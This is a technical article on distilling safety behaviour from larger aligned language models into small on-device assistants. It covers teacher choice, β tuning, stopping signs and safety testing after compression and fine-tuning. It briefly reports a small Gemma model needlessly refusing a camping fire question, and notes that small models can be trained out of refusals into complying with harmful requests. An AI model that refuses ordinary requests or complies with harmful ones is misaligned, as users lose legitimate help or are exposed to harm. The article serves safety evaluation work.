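| Ministral 3 | A 24B model in pretraining, then the stronger Mistral Medium 3 | Token probabilities | Preference training after distillation | None |
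| Gemma 4 | Not named | Not stated | Data filtering, then safety measures in later training | In words, without figures |

Qwen3's flagship models went through four stages of post-training, the last of which rewarded them for following instructions and matching human preferences. Six smaller models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, were instead trained to learn from the flagships, which took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process. Much of their alignment must therefore have come from distillation. But the Qwen3 report's alignment tests cover instruction-following, writing and general preference, so they don't show whether the smaller models also learned the flagships' refusals. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two-phase distillation for small models that also read images.

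Mistral found that the best teacher depended on the stage of training. In pretraining, its 24-billion-parameter model produced a better 14-billion-parameter student than the stronger Mistral Medium 3, but in later fine-tuning the students benefited from the stronger teacher. Mistral's 3-billion-parameter model was also more sensitive to training settings than the 8- and 14-billion-parameter ones, so settings that work for a larger model may not suit a small one.

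Google tested Gemma 4 without safety filters and reports "minimal policy violations" at every size, with few unjustified refusals. It gives no rates, so readers can't use the report to compare the 2.3-billion-parameter model with the 31-billion-parameter one. Meta's Llama 3.2 also relies on distillation, according to Cao and colleagues. A developer who builds on any of these models should measure its safety before changing anything.

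### A 1B assistant for a phone

Suppose a company wants to put a 1-billion-parameter assistant on a phone. It has a post-trained 1B model and aligned 8B and 70B models from the same family, all sharing a tokenizer. No published experiment matches this case, so the plan below draws on the most similar ones, and its example numbers are invented.

The company should first run all three models on the same prompts: clearly harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, ordinary requests, and questions the 1B model can't answer. This shows where each larger model behaves better. The penalty should apply only there, because elsewhere it would train the small model to behave worse. The company should exclude questions about what the model knows from the penalty, since the 1B model has to learn how confident to be from its own successes and failures.

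#### Which teacher?

The 8B model is the sensible default. In 16-bit form, it needs about 16 GB of memory, while the 70B model needs about 140 GB. The larger model may also add little. In *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL*, Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on mathematics with teachers of 30 and 235 billion parameters. The student gained more than 39 points on the 2025 AIME. The larger teacher scored almost 10 points higher, but the two teachers' students finished at about the same level.

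The 70B model is worth trying as the teacher if it handles borderline requests much better than the 8B model. A fair trial needs at least three short runs on the same prompts, one with each teacher and one with no teacher. The run with no teacher separates the teacher's effect from that of fine-tuning itself.

#### Checks before training

The company can screen both teachers without training anything, using the 1B model's own replies to a few hundred prompts.

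Developers can check how much the student's most probable tokens overlap with the teacher's. Very low overlap suggests that the student needs a warm-up, but high overlap doesn't mean that the teacher can improve the student.

The company can also check whether the teacher scores good replies higher than bad ones. On harmful requests, for example, the 8B model's average log-ratio might be −0.2 for good replies and −0.7 for bad ones, an encouraging difference of +0.5. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the averages might be −0.5 for helpful answers and −0.3 for needless refusals. Because the teacher scores the refusals higher there, the company should leave those prompts out of the penalty or try the 70B model on them.

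Cao and colleagues add a third check, the student's average loss on text the teacher wrote, which is lower when the student predicts that text better. This loss needs to be considered together with the teacher's own ability. On easy mathematics problems, a 0.5-billion-parameter student had marginally the lowest loss on text from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, but that teacher produced the worst of three students, which scored 41.8%, compared with 44.0% for the best.

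These checks can rule out a bad teacher, but none of them predicts success reliably. A short training run is better evidence.

#### Warm-up, and what to copy

If the 1B model almost never shows a wanted behaviour, such as asking a user in distress whether they are safe, the company should first fine-tune it briefly on the teacher's examples.

A model that already shows the behaviour probably doesn't need a warm-up on safety answers. The warm-up also carries a risk, since small models have become easier to misuse after copying a safer model's replies. The company should include helpful answers to harmless requests in the warm-up data and repeat the safety tests afterwards.

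The developer next chooses whether to copy the 8B model or only the change that alignment made to it. Copying the change also requires the version from before alignment, which doubles the memory to about 32 GB. This method suits a behaviour that the small model already shows fairly often, such as refusing 30% of clearly harmful requests. If the small model almost never shows the behaviour, copying the whole model or warming up first is more promising. Many developers release only a base model and a finished assistant, and the difference between those two reflects learning to hold a conversation as well as alignment.

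#### Setting β

The formula for the best policy gives a starting range for β. Suppose the 8B model refuses one harmful request 99% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores compliance 0.5 points above refusal. Suppose the 8B model also needlessly refuses one harmless request 80% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores an answer 0.5 points above refusal.

| β | Best policy refuses the harmful request | Best policy answers the harmless request |
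|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Almost never | Almost always |
| 0.1 | 40% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 57% |
| 1 | 98% | 29% |

A high β protects the model from the reward's mistakes but preserves the teacher's, and a low β does the reverse, so no single value handles both. It is better to drop the anchoring penalty on prompts where the teacher is worse, choose β for the rest, and fix any reward errors that turn up.

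A 1B model will fall short of these ideal rates, so the company still has to search for a good β. It could make short runs with β set to 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, then repeat the best two with several random seeds. It should also try shrinking β during training, which worked best in the mathematics experiment that combined a reward with a teacher penalty. These values assume a particular reward scale, so if the company multiplies every reward by ten, it also has to multiply β by ten.

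#### When to stop

The choice between runs should depend on behaviour on new prompts, because both the reward and the divergence can improve while the model gets worse. Several signs justify stopping a run or going back to an earlier checkpoint:

- Replies grow until they hit the length limit, or shrink to a few stock words.
- The divergence keeps falling, but behaviour on new prompts no longer improves.
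- The model refuses more harmless requests.
- The teacher's scores favour the student's worse replies and keep doing so.
- Abilities outside the training prompts decline.

In Patiño and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the student's score on a test of graduate-level science fell by about 10% after the 40th update with the 235-billion-parameter teacher, but stayed fairly stable with the 30-billion-parameter teacher. They suspect that the gap in capacity between the larger teacher and the student caused the decline, but two runs can't establish that. Whatever the cause, a test of mathematics alone would have missed the decline.

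If the model trained without a teacher does as well as the others, the company should ship it. It is cheaper to reproduce and can't have inherited a hidden flaw from a teacher.

### Adapting the teacher to the student

If neither teacher produces good results, the company can change the teaching method. Cao and colleagues' method discards any teacher that scores too low on a small validation set and sorts the training problems by difficulty, measured by the length of a worked solution or by the student's loss. The student then works from easy problems to hard ones, starting with a weaker teacher and switching to a stronger one partway through.

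The table gives their results for Qwen students, averaged over three runs. They used a student with 3 billion parameters for MATH, a set of competition problems, and one with 0.5 billion for the other tests.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 47.5 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| Smaller teacher only | 44.9 | 55.0 | 51.8 | 45.4 |
| Larger teacher only | 44.6 | 54.6 | 51.4 | 45.5 |
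| Smaller then larger teacher, problems in random order | 46.0 | 55.0 | 52.6 | 46.3 |
| Smaller then larger teacher, easy problems first | 48.2 | 56.6 | 55.5 | 48.8 |
| Larger then smaller teacher, easy problems first | 45.1 | 55.2 | 52.5 | 46.3 |

The full method beat the better single teacher by 1.6 to 3.7 points. Reversing the order of the teachers removed most of that gain, even though the student saw the same problems and two teachers. Exactly when the teachers switched mattered little. The large gains over the first row on StrategyQA and ARC-Challenge, which test commonsense and science reasoning, are less impressive than they look because the untrained students often failed to give their answers in the required format.

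The method trains on the teachers' text, so it also works when a developer can't see the teachers' probabilities. In the phone case, the 8B model could cover clear requests and the 70B model could cover borderline ones.

*TeacherGRPO*, by Lei and colleagues, instead trains the teacher to write correct reasoning that the student finds probable. The reward for matching the student starts with the tokens on which the two models differ most and gradually expands to the rest. The length penalty exempts steps where either model is uncertain, since those are likely to be important. A KL penalty also keeps the teacher close to its original version.

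In the paper's main table, the adapted teacher's students scored an average of 4.9 points higher for a Qwen pair and 3.0 points higher for a Gemma pair, across three distillation methods and four reasoning tests. The paper's text gives larger averages, which don't match the table. On two of the tests, a Qwen student averaged 42.7% with the adapted teacher, 38.1% with a medium-sized assistant model, and 38.2% when Lei and colleagues discarded the hardest tenth of the examples. With a different distillation method, the adapted teacher's lead over the assistant was only 0.8 points. Gains on competition mathematics were also mostly small, for instance from 24.8% to 25.5%.

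Neither method has a published test on refusals or honesty. Adapting an aligned teacher by rewarding it for text that the small model assigns high probability could teach it the small model's bad behavior, including compliance with harmful requests. In mathematics, checking the answer guards against this. For safety, a company would need a reliable judge instead, and should repeat the teacher's safety tests on the adapted teacher before using it. Progressive teachers seem safer to try first because they leave both aligned models unchanged.

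### Tests the small model needs for itself

A teacher model's safety results are weak evidence about its student's safety, so the small model needs the same tests, plus several under conditions its teacher may never encounter.

| Condition | What to run |
|---|---|
| After further training | Fine-tune copies on harmless tasks that customers are likely to choose, then repeat the safety tests |
| After compression | Test the exact file that will go on the phone |
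| Other languages | Harmful and harmless requests in every language the product supports |
| Other formats | The normal chat template, a minimal one and none at all, with any reasoning mode on and off |
| Over-refusal | Count full answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous |

Shang and colleagues found that a safety test can mislead if the model is trained further afterward. Other abilities need checking after further training too. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant only on company documents, its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%. When at least 30% of the data was ordinary chat, the model kept most of this ability. Chat replies from the 8B model itself worked better than replies from a 32B model, so a larger model may not be the best source of chat data for customers who adapt a small one.

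**Compression.** Phones have little memory, so developers store each parameter in fewer bits. Gemma 4's smallest model takes 4.6 GB in 16-bit form and 0.8 GB in its mobile form, which mixes 2-bit and 4-bit parameters. Google trains the compressed versions to tolerate the lower precision and reports little loss of quality, but gives no separate safety figures for them. Rounding shifts a model's probabilities slightly, which could change whether it refuses or complies when the two are almost equally likely. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of on-device models with under a billion parameters, follows good practice by testing every model in the 4-bit form in which it will run.

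A small model needs separate safety tests in each language and reasoning mode it will be used in. Mistral's 3-billion-parameter base model scores 70.7 on the MMLU knowledge test in English but 48.9 in Korean, and a model that understands a language less well may also be worse at recognising harmful requests in it. Reasoning modes change what the model writes before its answer. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning, and a safe result in one mode doesn't establish safety in the other.

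**Over-refusal.** Patiño and colleagues describe a small model that was more cautious than its larger relative. The smallest Gemma 4 model refused to explain how to make a fire on a camping trip, while the 31-billion-parameter model warned about the risks and then explained the steps. After 150 updates of distillation on survival questions, the small model also gave practical instructions. Patiño and colleagues don't report whether it became more willing to answer harmful questions too, which a company would need to know before deploying it.

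All these tests need enough prompts to detect rare failures. If a model complies with none of 100 harmful requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 requests, the limit falls to about 0.3%. A phone assistant may receive millions of requests, so even a 0.3% rate could mean many failures.

### Why downloadable models need more robust safety

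A company that runs a model on its own servers controls the chat template, can filter requests and replies, and can withdraw a version that proves unsafe. Once it publishes the parameters, anyone can remove the filters, change the template or continue training, and copies stay in use after the company releases a fix. Google's decision to test Gemma 4 without filters therefore makes sense. Much the same risks apply to a phone assistant if users can extract the model from the app.

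The camping example shows how little training it can take to change what a small model refuses. Someone with worse intentions could use the same tools to remove important refusals. Since distillation from a safe teacher gives little protection against deliberately harmful training data, the company should also consider how much harm a downloadable model could do with its refusals removed. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model may protect people better than training it to refuse.

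Extra safeguards can use little enough memory and computation to run on a phone, although a determined user can remove them too. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) trains a soft prompt, a short series of numerical inputs placed before the user's text, to reproduce the effect of a separate safety model. The soft prompt adds less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computation.

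A separate classifier is another option. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) distils two of Meta's Llama Guard classifiers into models 16 to about 2,000 times smaller. One wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 11.5% for the 1-billion-parameter teacher and 4.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The teachers were slightly better at classifying ordinary unsafe prompts.

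### Memory, hidden probabilities and licences

A large teacher takes up a lot of memory even though it doesn't generate any text during on-policy training. Patiño and colleagues' 235-billion-parameter teacher needed more than 400 GB, so they ran it on a separate server and sent it the student's text. Returning the probabilities then became a bottleneck. A 1,000-token reply with a 150,000-token vocabulary produces 150 million probabilities, so most programs keep only the most probable tokens at each position. Generating 64 student replies together instead of one at a time also cut generation time from 80 seconds to 2.

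Compressing the teacher also saves memory, shrinking Gemma 4's largest model from 64 GB to about 19 GB. Compression alters the probabilities the student will learn from, so the company should first compare the compressed teacher with the original on a sample of replies.

Many of the strongest models can't serve as anchors. Cao and colleagues note that proprietary models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 expose only their outputs, so a developer can only imitate their text. Even an interface that returns a few probabilities may not be enough. A reverse KL needs the teacher's probability for the tokens that the student chose, and an interface that lists only the teacher's most likely tokens will often omit them.

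Licences can rule out a teacher that is technically suitable. Some providers' terms forbid customers from using a model's outputs to train competing models, and this can cover written examples as well as probabilities. Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such restriction. The company should check the licence of every model in the chain, including any that wrote its training data, before it pays for the first training run.
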